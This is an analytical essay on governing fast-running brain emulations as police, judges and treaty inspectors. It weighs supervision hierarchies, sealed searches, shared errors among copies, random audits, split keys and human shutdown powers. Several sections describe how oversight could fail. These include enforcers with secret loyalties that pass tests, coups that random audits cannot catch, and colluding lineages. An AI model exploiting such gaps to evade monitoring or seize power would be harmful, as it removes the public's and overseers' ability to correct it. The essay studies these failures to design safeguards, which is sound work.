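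This objection is stronger against a whole civilisation of loyal copies than against a police force. Hanson accepts that workers copied from one intensively trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to agree on values, and a police force could be such a group. It could keep one saved state trained in accounting and another in computer break-ins. However, someone still has to enforce his contracts and property rights quickly enough for fast minds.

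### Who supervises the officers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses how to organise emulations so that the group remains trustworthy. His main worry is that making emulations more capable might corrupt their motives. He suggests giving each enhancement to a few of them first, while a panel of unenhanced colleagues studies the effects. The rest receive it only if the panel is satisfied, and any emulation corrupted by the enhancement loses its say in important decisions.

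A police service could update its saved state in the same way. It would have to do so often, because for residents running 1,000 times faster than humans, a state saved one clock year ago would be 1,000 subjective years out of date. The weakness, as Bostrom says, is that the panel can check its tests only on minds like those it already knows, but must then apply them to different ones.

Bostrom also describes a hierarchy with one police agent for every two workers, one special police agent for every two police agents, and so on up. Supervisors see everything their subordinates do, while subordinates see only the instructions they receive. A supervisor can pause or delete a subordinate, return it to an earlier state, or test it with a fake invitation to join a conspiracy. Bostrom thinks these advantages might let each level control a somewhat more intelligent level below it, with a few humans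 at the top.

All these supervisors cost less than one might expect. If there is one for every *m* minds in the level below, the total for all the levels is

1/*m* + 1/*m*² + 1/*m*³ + … = 1/(*m* − 1)

of what the workers cost. With *m* = 2 the hierarchy doubles the bill. With *m* = 100 it adds 1.01%, so supervising the police costs almost nothing beyond the 1% for the police themselves.

Bostrom was writing about differences in intelligence, but a government could try the same arrangement with speed. Humans would supervise minds running at 10 times human speed, which would supervise minds at 100 times, which would supervise minds at 1,000 times. Nobody would have to watch a mind more than ten times faster than their own. But if a human had to read a warning from the bottom level before anyone could act, ten minutes of reading would last a subjective week for the minds at that level. The lower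 levels would therefore need the authority to stop a suspect on their own, and the humans would mostly review those decisions afterward.

Bostrom admits that his hierarchy sounds like "a rather horrible North Korean labor camp". He would at least use volunteers, house them comfortably and let them quit at any time. He would store those who quit and commit to restarting them later in better conditions. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems.

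If shifts were short, keeping such promises would take a lot of computing power. With a million posts running at a speedup of 1,000, three billion officers would finish their shifts each clock day. Letting just one day's officers live on at human speed would take three times as much computing power as the whole force. Storing them would take fewer resources, but they would then depend on a future government to restart them.

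### Searches that reveal only a crime

Close policing usually means that officials learn a great deal about innocent people. Hanson suggests in *Rules* that short-lived copies could avoid this. An isolated police copy would read private data in as much detail as it liked. If it found no violation, it would end, and outsiders would learn only that the search had found nothing. Such a copy could spend what it experienced as a full working day on a bookkeeper's accounts and private letters, and finish within about half a minute of human time.

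The law would have to define what the copy may report. A copy told to report anything suspicious could reveal almost anything, while one told to look only for forged invoices would not report a planned murder. A court would also need the evidence after the copy had ended, so the searched data would have to stay sealed in case of a trial. A judge would have to limit the number of searches as well as the scope of each, because officials could learn too much by searching repeatedly. In principle, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility among a million.

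A suspect who wants to prove innocence without giving up a secret could use Hanson's sealed exchange, the "safe" that a fast ruler might use to reassure doubters. Hanson works through the details in his blog post *Bits Of Secrets*. Inside the sealed computer, or "box", the suspect's copy might, for example, let the investigator's copy search the suspect's private stores for stolen goods. The operator erases the whole box once the investigator's copy has answered "yes" or "no".

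A conversation that ended early could leak secrets through its length, so Hanson would run every box for a standard time. He would also hide which outside sources the copies had consulted and would not let them report how confident they were. The suspect's copy might threaten to hurt the investigator unless the answer was "yes", so Hanson adds an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can return "void" if they suspect a threat. At a speedup of 1,000, an hour in the box takes 3.6 seconds, but a human investigator would first need to have an emulation to use it.

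### Inspectors from rival states

States that distrust each other face the same problem on a larger scale, since each fears the other's inspectors will steal its secrets. Bostrom adds that digital minds may leave few physical traces when they work on a new weapon, and that even a perfect lie detector might not help. A leader could order subordinates to break a treaty and hide it from everyone, then erase the memory of giving the order and pass the test.

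Shulman proposes joint inspection teams of emulations. Each state contributes copies of a mind it trusts, and the team runs inside a program that is designed to protect its members from tampering and whose code anyone can read. Every member can check the team's cameras and other sources of information. The teams observe and test everyone in both countries, including the leaders' subordinates, and each member has an independent way to warn the world of a breach. Their messages must be public, and short enough to leave little room for hidden codes. The operators regularly reset the members to their saved states, so they forget what they have seen.

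Keeping messages short would not be enough to protect military secrets. A team of inspectors allowed to send one byte per clock hour could transmit less than nine kilobytes a year, but it could give the position of a hidden base to within about ten metres in six bytes. It would be safer to let inspectors choose from a few fixed messages, such as "no breach" and "breach", and send them only at set times.

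Such teams might make it possible to enforce a treaty on speed caps, because they could count what was running in a data centre without telling a rival what the minds were working on. But they would not punish a breach. Shulman thinks states could extend the arrangement until it amounted to a single world authority. Bostrom likewise says an agency strong enough to enforce vital treaties against the states that signed them would in effect be a world government.

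### Asking the people who wrote the rule

Emulated judges would still have to decide how old laws apply to new practices. For emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans, a constitution adopted one clock year ago would be older than Magna Carta is for us. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that we can't find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas created by later technology, because writing preserves too little of a person's views. If a lawmaker's mind were preserved, judges could ask it what the lawmaker would have thought.

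If a police officer pauses a suspect for a week, a court may have to decide whether the pause violates a constitutional ban on detention without a hearing. The people who wrote the ban may never have considered pauses, but the court could start stored copies of them, explain the case and ask. The copies would still hold the views they had when they wrote the text, because they would not have lived through the intervening centuries. Hanson expects courts to treat private wishes similarly, by asking archived or retired emulations what they wanted.

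The briefing could still influence the answer. An author might have to learn about a thousand years of unfamiliar customs to understand the case, and whoever chose the summary would have considerable power. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting many copies of the author, giving them the evidence in different orders and letting them compare conclusions. If the order changes the verdict, the author's original views probably do not settle the question.

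An author might also change its mind for good reasons after hearing what had happened since. The proposed check is to give a less-informed copy an accurate summary of the new view. If that copy is sure the new view breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the court should suspect drift. A very cautious institution could go further and keep its judges away from any argument that might change their minds. This would make it very stable but unable to correct a moral mistake.

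Drafters of constitutions also disagree with each other. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both attended the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787, but by 1791 they disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. Many judges would also say that the public adopted the text, not its drafters' private intentions. A state could address this objection by preserving a random sample of the voters who approved the text.

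Another difficulty is that, as long as scanning destroys the brain, a state could preserve human lawmakers or voters only at the end of their lives, perhaps decades after the vote. Emulated drafters could save copies of themselves on the day they signed.

### The part of a case that stays slow

Faster judges shorten only the parts of a case that depend on thinking. If a case now takes time *T*, and a share *f* of it can run *s* times faster, the new total is

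*T* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

Emulated police and judges can shorten a case only so far if parts of it cannot be sped up, a limit computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If 80% of a one-year case can run 1,000 times faster and 20% cannot, the case still takes 73 days, or about 200 subjective years for parties running at that speed. Even infinitely fast judges could not cut the case to less than a fifth of its original length.

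The table applies the formula to a case that now takes one year, assuming the judges and parties run at the same speed.

| Share that can speed up | Clock time, *s* = 100 | Subjective time, *s* = 100 | Clock time, *s* = 1,000 | Subjective time, *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76 days | 21 years | 73 days | 201 years |
| 95% | 22 days | 6 years | 19 days | 51 years |
| 99% | 7 days | 2 years | 4 days | 11 years |
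| 99.9% | 4 days | 1.1 years | 18 hours | 2 years |
| 100% | 3.7 days | 1 year | 9 hours | 1 year |

A dispute between two emulations over a software contract might come close to the bottom row, since the witnesses and evidence can all move at the court's speed. A dispute involving a human cannot, because an eight-hour day of human testimony adds eleven subjective months at a speedup of 1,000. Laboratory tests, visits to a building and a human lawyer's preparation add far more. The court could shorten the parties' subjective wait by letting them run slowly or pause, provided that neither side's rivals gain from it.

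### Fast courts with a human court above them

Legislators could respond by dividing the work by speed. Emulated judges would make the first decisions and hear appeals, and human judges would decide a few test cases that settle what the law means for everyone. The table gives illustrative times and shows which of the five steps of accountability each level would restore.

| Level | Who acts | Clock time | Subjective time, *s* = 1,000 | Step restored |
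|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol and audit | Emulated officers | 30 seconds | 8 hours | Noticing a breach |
| First decision | One emulated judge | 10 minutes | 1 week | Judging it, and ordering a stop or a sanction |
| Appeal | Emulated judges copied from several different people | 1.5 hours | 2 months | Correcting the judgment and undoing a wrong sanction |
| Test case | Human judges | 6 months | 500 years | Changing the rule, as far as interpretation can |
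| Statutes and elections | Human legislators and voters | Years | Thousands of years | Making the rule and replacing officeholders |

Initial decisions would take little computing power. If a million emulated residents running at 1,000 times human speed each brought one case per subjective century, they would bring ten million cases per clock year. If each case took 100 subjective hours of a judge's time, the judges together would need about 0.01% as much computing power as the residents. Each case could go to a fresh copy of a judge who was not tired and had not met the parties.

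Hanson thinks legal systems may have to work harder to keep coalitions of clans from influencing their decisions. Courts could choose judges from clans that have no business with either side. He also suggests using copies to reveal unconscious bias. For example, a court could start two copies of a judge and give them files that differ only in the name of the defendant's clan. If one convicted and the other acquitted, the clan's name would be the likely reason, though the court would have to repeat the test to rule out chance.

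Cases between humans and emulations would need different deadlines. A human who loses a ten-minute case still needs time to read the decision and find a lawyer. If the law allowed 30 clock days to appeal, the emulated winner would wait 82 subjective years for a final result. In the meantime, the fast judge could still order easily reversible steps, such as holding the disputed money, and could let the winner use part of it in return for a guarantee of repayment if the appeal succeeds.

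If human judges decided 70 test cases a year, they would hear about one in every 143,000 cases that the emulated courts decide. They could choose cases on which emulated judges disagreed and add some at random to catch rules that every emulated judge misread in the same way. While they spent six months on one case, the courts below would decide another five million. Reopening all those judgments would overwhelm the courts, so most rulings would have to apply only to later cases.

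The fast courts might also build up centuries of precedent before a human judge read any of it. To prevent this, an emulated judge's decision could bind only the parties unless the human court adopted it as a general rule. The law would then stay short enough for humans to read, although it would not cover many new practices for centuries of subjective time. Human courts rely on precedent partly to make different judges treat similar cases alike, but copies of a judge started from the same saved state would probably do so without it, at least when they received similar files.

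The human court could remove every judge copied from a single saved state at once by withdrawing that state, a power no present court has over its judges. It would need a tested replacement ready, because the fastest residents would go nearly three subjective years without judges for each clock day of delay.

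## Whether emulated enforcers can be trusted

A human court that can withdraw a saved state has real power over its emulated judges and police if it learns of misconduct in time and nobody else can restart that state. Neither condition is certain, and a fast force that turned against the public could do great damage before a human finished reading the first complaint.

### Choosing the mind and keeping the file

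If every officer in a police force is a copy of the same emulated mind, whoever chooses that mind decides the character of the whole force. Suppose one applicant in a thousand secretly puts a particular politician above the constitution. A human force of 10,000 would contain about ten such officers, and they might never meet. A force of 10,000 copies of one applicant would probably contain none, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 10,000 officers would share that loyalty.

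A politician who wanted a disloyal force would try to create one deliberately. Staged tests might miss the problem, because an officer who is loyal to one person may behave perfectly until that person gives an order. The best protection is probably to let rivals do some of the testing. Opposition parties and courts could each run their own tests on copies of the candidate, without telling the government what the tests are.

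Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", artificial agents that two distrustful parties might build to enforce an agreement. The more skilled party could hide a flaw that the other cannot find. They suggest that the less skilled party design the agent and the more skilled party inspect it, but this fails if the less skilled party cannot build a capable enough agent. Emulation would ease this problem, since even a poor country has capable and honest people it could scan. The country would still have to trust whoever did the scanning and wrote the software.

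The saved state also needs protection after a mind has been chosen. If every post restarts from the file after each shift of eight subjective hours, someone who swapped the file could replace the entire force within 29 seconds of real time. A government could publish a digital fingerprint of the approved state, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and data centre operators could refuse to start any file that did not match. This would stop a secret swap wherever the operators were honest, but it would not correct a bad choice of mind.

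Several institutions could also hold keys to the file. Suppose there are five keyholders, and each independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If any one key could start the police force, there would be a 41% chance that a corrupt keyholder could start it. Requiring all five keys would cut that risk to 0.001%, but there would be a 41% chance that the force couldn't be started in an emergency. Requiring three of the five puts both risks at about 0.9%. These figures would no longer hold if one party won an election and appointed three of the keyholders, because those three would not be independent.

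Emulated enforcers could also be stolen. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find its psychological weaknesses, then use what worked against every other copy. A police force copied from several people would be harder to defeat this way.

### Copies that share their mistakes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed why a group can judge better than its members. If eleven judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 92% of the time. But eleven copies of one judge, started from the same saved state and given the same file, would all reach the same answer, so the majority would be right only 70% of the time, no matter how many copies were added.

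*AGI and Lock-in* suggests giving many artificial minds slightly different backgrounds and taking a majority vote. This removes errors that are effectively random, but not errors the copies share. Suppose that a shared blind spot leads every copy astray in 20% of cases, and that in the other cases each copy is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each copy is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of eleven would be right in almost 80% of cases, and even a thousand copies could not exceed 80%. The paper notes a similar limit for computer hardware, where repeating data protects it against scattered faults but not against a meteor that hits the whole computer.

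Judges copied from different people would have more varied blind spots, but the committee that chose them might prefer people who think alike. Independence also makes a majority decision less reliable when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If a new practice is so confusing that each of eleven independent judges has a 40% chance of deciding correctly, the majority will be right only 25% of the time.

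Using identical judges also removes a warning sign, because disagreement among human judges can show a higher court that a rule needs attention. If copies of one judge decide ten million cases a year and misread a rule that applies to 1% of them, they will produce 100,000 wrong judgments without any dissent. Another copy hearing an appeal would uphold the mistake unless it received new evidence or arguments.

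Consistent mistakes are at least easier to correct once someone finds them. The court can search for every case that used the misread rule and reopen those judgments together, whereas the errors of a thousand human judges are scattered and have separate causes. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) similarly concedes that algorithms used in government can be more consistent than human bureaucracies and easier to inspect and challenge. For emulated judges, the advantage depends on someone outside the group looking for errors.

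### What resetting removes

An emulated officer who lasts one shift has no time to become corrupt, but also no time to notice a pattern of abuse. Suppose police illegally detain someone in one shift out of every thousand. A human officer who works 4,500 shifts over twenty years would see four or five of these detentions and might begin to suspect a policy. Nearly all officers who last one shift would see none, and the few who saw one could not tell whether it was an isolated mistake.

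Resetting can also preserve attitudes that a society has outgrown. Police in England arrested men for consensual sex with each other until Parliament changed the law in 1967. A force that restarted every day from a state saved in 1950 could read about the new law and would presumably obey it. But its officers would keep treating gay men with the attitudes of 1950 for as long as the government used that state.

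*AGI and Lock-in* proposes giving tasks that need little background to minds that operators reset often, and tasks that need long experience to longer-running minds. Less experienced minds would supervise the longer-running ones and retest them frequently. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could still prevent catastrophic ones. A police service could apply this idea by employing a few inspectors with long memories to look for patterns across shifts. Those inspectors would be exposed to the slow corruption that resetting is meant to prevent, so the service would have to watch them more closely than ordinary officers.

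Officers could also keep learning while their earlier selves supervise the changes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a mind might observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. If each version judged only the next one, a hundred small updates could add up to a mind that the first version would have rejected. Giving the original a permanent veto would prevent this, but it would also let an officer with the police attitudes of 1950 block its own reform.

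### Orders that someone might refuse

Rulers have always needed many people to obey them, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within days.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection even in established democracies. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. A small group could also keep the most powerful systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into computers.

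Copying enforcers would make refusal a weaker check on unlawful orders. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is about one in 38,000. If the 100 are copies of one person in the same situation, the chance is 90%. A ruler who could test the order on a spare copy would know in advance whether the others would obey.

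Real people do not decide independently, and a plot may survive a few refusals. But people's influence on each other can also spread disobedience. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, 26 of 40 people followed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level. When two supposed fellow participants, who were secretly working with Milgram, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 continued to the highest level. A force of identical copies would have no unusually brave member to set an example.

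The warning about secret loyalties also applies to emulations. If engineers can barely alter an emulated mind, as Hanson assumes, they would have trouble installing a hidden loyalty, but a ruler could look for someone who already had it. Emulations also have an advantage over an AI built to obey, because a scanned person may have a conscience. If selectors choose someone who would refuse to fire on a crowd, every copy would probably refuse, and a ruler with no other force would have no one to carry out the order. The ruler could then replace them with copies of a more obedient mind, so the public needs control over replacements as well as the first choice.

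Fear restrains human forces too, and emulated officers might feel less of it. Shulman imagines two nuclear powers, each able to destroy the other but only by losing 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death. A population of copies willing to die for a shared cause could regard the loss as routine turnover and restore its numbers on new hardware built with the spoils of war. A government that recruited officers because they did not mind ending after a shift would be choosing people with a similar attitude.

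Such officers would also be hard to punish. Bostrom and Shulman point out that legal systems assume individuals fear personal punishment, an assumption that fails for minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group. They suggest that sanctions may have to target the group's goals or the people who created the minds. A court could not jail an officer who will be gone in 29 seconds, but it could prosecute the official who chose the saved state or fine the company that ran it.

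### Regimes that outlast their rulers

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became freer after Mao's death. In extracts from his chapter on totalitarianism published on Econlib (2005), Caplan calls succession the key to a long-lived regime. He also argues that competition between states makes succession harder, because a totalitarian state that isolates its future leaders from freer societies falls behind those societies, while leaders who are exposed to them may lose faith in the system.

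Caplan sees two great dangers: technology that solves the problem of succession, and movement towards world government. Emulated enforcement could contribute to both. A regime could restart its founder or police chief with the convictions they held at the start, and the joint inspection teams that Shulman proposes could grow into a single world authority.

Caplan put a 5% probability on a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand (Econlib, 2008). This is a considered guess, and he made it without emulations specifically in mind. For emulated subjects running at 1,000 times human speed, a regime that lasted one clock year would last a thousand subjective years.

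How much succession matters is disputed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so most dictators lose power for other reasons. But emulated enforcers could also protect dictators from revolt. The paper distinguishes revolts that the regime's own forces join or allow from revolts that succeed against those forces. Loyal artificial forces would eliminate the first kind, and a regime much stronger than its population could defeat the second.

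The paper argues that a regime could be made to last for millions of years, but it does not claim that anyone is likely to build one. It presents as solid its claims about storing values without error and defending a dominant institution. It expresses less certainty that the minds running the regime would stay faithful, because it cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. Emulations seem harder to keep faithful than an AI whose goals are cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, because human values appear to be spread across habits and intuitions that experience can shift.

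A society could choose permanence in stages. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a dominant institution could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to extend its security to centuries. The risk of entering a political order that nobody can ever leave, like the risk of legal collapse, might build up in subjective time. At a speedup of 1,000, a risk of 0.1% per subjective year would reach 63% after one clock year.

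Some stability would be desirable, to spare humans the constant upheavals of a faster society and to protect basic rights. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as votes and moral reflection. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially choices that might remove the wish to reverse them. Staffing the police with a mind chosen for unshakeable loyalty comes close to such a choice. Legislators could give every saved state an expiry date, so that the public had to choose again, but the old force must take no part in the selection.

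### What random checks can find

As with a fast elected official, random sampling works well against frequent misconduct but poorly against a single act. If a share *q* of a force's records shows misconduct and auditors read *n* records at random, the chance that they find at least one bad record is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If 1% of records showed misconduct, an auditor who read 300 of them would therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The table is based on the assumptions that each record takes ten minutes to read and that an auditor always recognises misconduct.

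| Records read, out of a million | Reading time | Chance of detecting misconduct in 1% of records | Chance of detecting misconduct in 0.1% of records | Chance of finding one decisive act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 hours | 95% | 26% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 500 hours | Nearly 100% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 5,000 hours | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 3% |
| 950,000 | 158,000 hours | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

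At a speedup of 1,000, a post that produced one record per subjective hour would produce a million records in about 42 clock days. Taking bribes usually becomes profitable through repetition, so a modest audit of those records would probably expose it. But a coup has to succeed only once, and it might be over before anyone read the records.

Auditors could improve their chances by concentrating on dangerous acts. Suppose software picks out the 10,000 most consequential records and has a 90% chance of including the decisive one. Ten people could read them all in about a month. But the officers would experience that month as 83 years, and the public would have to trust the selection software.

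A hundred emulated auditors at a speedup of 1,000 could read all million records in under two hours of clock time. But they would raise the same questions of selection, shared error and loyalty as the police they were checking. Auditors, whether fast or slow, also need records that the officers cannot write or alter, so the data centres should keep them.

### Dividing control

Bostrom and Shulman propose that societies build autonomous AI security and military forces only under the joint supervision and control of several stakeholders, with active measures against coups. They also observe that a state may find it easier to trust an enforcer built by its own people than one it shares with a rival. This is an obstacle to joint control, because the easiest forces to build may be those that one government controls.

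Within a country, rival parties could each nominate a person to be scanned, and officers from different lineages could patrol together. *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly advises present governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Rivals would probably report each other's crimes, but they would also obstruct each other's work. If two officers had to agree on every arrest and each wrongly objected to 5% of justified ones, about 10% of justified arrests would fail.

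The lineages might also discover common interests, since all of them could benefit from more processors and fewer inspections, and they would have plenty of subjective time to negotiate. Resetting officers after each shift helps, because no officer can then spend years building a conspiracy. Bostrom and Shulman warn more generally that better coordination within small groups can weaken the larger society's control over them, as when companies form a cartel.

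Control of the hardware is a cruder but perhaps more dependable safeguard. If courts, the legislature and the central government each ran a third of the police processors, any of them could shut down its share, but humans would need time to decide whether to do so, which is a weakness of this safeguard.

Permission to run could instead expire automatically, with the processors stopping unless several institutions renewed it every clock day. A force running at a speedup of 1,000 that turned against the public would then have at most 2.7 subjective years before it shut down, unless it had taken control of the hardware. Hourly renewal would reduce this to six weeks. But officials who had to renew permission every hour would soon do it without thinking, and one missed renewal would leave the whole population without police.

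Public records would let journalists, opposition parties and other emulations look for abuses that official auditors had missed. Some investigations have to stay secret for a while, but a government could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each record immediately and the text later, so that nobody could rewrite it undetected in between. The fingerprint would not show whether the record was accurate in the first place.

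### Decisions kept for humans

A law could require human approval for a few acts, such as using force against biological humans, permanently deleting a mind, postponing an election or replacing the police's saved state. Changes to this list should also require human approval. A million police posts at a speedup of 1,000, each making one decision per subjective hour, would make 24 billion decisions a clock day. If one in a million needed approval, humans would have to review 24,000 a day. To reduce that to 24, the list could cover only one decision in a billion.

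Engin and colleagues would reserve much more for humans. They describe a "Non-Delegable Core" of government decisions that no algorithm should make, however capable. It includes decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify beforehand. They say a human must take part in each decision, not just review it afterwards. Nearly everything police do is coercive, so applying this literally to an emulated force would slow it to human speed.

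Engin and colleagues are concerned with algorithmic systems, and it is unclear whether their argument excludes emulated people. They argue that legitimate power needs somebody who bears responsibility for using it and whom others can sanction, remove or overrule, not that humans judge better. An emulated judge with a long career, property and a reputation could arguably meet that test, but a copy that ends after one shift could not. A government might therefore let long-lived emulated officials make most coercive decisions and keep the irreversible ones for biological humans, though Engin and colleagues might well object that final authority must rest with a human.

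They also consider the objection that humans who write the rules remain in charge. They answer that the core consists of decisions that rules written in advance can't adequately settle. Such decisions would be common with fast minds because rules would go out of date so quickly.

Human approval can also become a formality. Engin and colleagues describe a paradox: as a system improves, the pressure to defer to it grows. They cite the gradual removal of human review from Robodebt. Suppose an emulated force is right about 99.9% of yes-or-no decisions and a human reviewer is independently right about 95%. When they disagree, the human is right less than 2% of the time. A sensible reviewer would soon stop objecting, and would then also approve a request that was part of a coup.

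Reviewers could avoid some of this by checking, for example, whether an arrest plan requires postponing an election and whether the legislature has agreed. They can check this even if they can't tell whether the plan is wise. For the most serious acts, a law could require unanimous approval from twelve citizens chosen at random. If each had an even chance of wrongly approving and they decided independently, the chance that all twelve did so would be one in 4,096. This would restore some of the protection people once had because a ruler's soldiers could refuse orders. Approval would take hours or days, which is acceptable for postponing an election but too slow to stop an attack in progress.

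A short list of decisions that need approval cannot prevent harm that builds up from many small ones. For example, officers might stop supporters of one party slightly more often than everybody else, without any single stop being serious enough to need approval. Engin and colleagues recognise this problem and call for an institution that continuously monitors such patterns and has the power to correct them. Random sampling would suit that task well.

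### Whether the chain of watchers ends

Engin and colleagues reject the idea that a second AI system can make the first accountable. They argue that the second system lengthens the chain of authority without making it end with a person. The same is true if emulated inspectors watch emulated police and other emulations watch the inspectors. Human supervisors at the top would depend on reports and could check only a small part of them.

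Human societies have never fully solved this problem either. They usually make institutions watch each other, so that wrongdoing needs the cooperation or failure of several at once. Suppose each of *m* watchers independently fails with probability *p*, and there is also a probability *c* that some common cause makes all of them fail together. The chance that every watcher fails is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*m*.

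If each watcher has a 10% chance of failing independently (*p*) and there is a 1% chance that a common cause makes them all fail (*c*), one watcher fails 10.9% of the time, two both fail 2% of the time and three all fail 1.1% of the time. With ten watchers, the figure is still 1%. After the first few, reducing the common causes helps more than adding watchers, for instance by using different people, emulation software and hardware suppliers. The watchers would also have to be unable to bargain privately, since fast minds could try to strike a deal many times a day.

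A ruler who relied on emulated police would face the same problem. A commenter in an online discussion of Forethought's report on coups pointed out that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, and cannot easily use humans to control it. An emulated force might have human ambitions, and a ruler who had dismissed the army would have nobody else to call on. This risk might discourage a cautious ruler, but that would help the public little if the police took power instead.

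Rival lineages, split keys and public records increase the number of parties that would have to collude, but none of them removes the need to trust somebody. Human control of the electricity supply comes closest to removing it, because cutting the power works whether or not the officers are honest. The people controlling the supply would still have to know when to cut it, and most of what they knew about the force would come from its own records or from emulated auditors.
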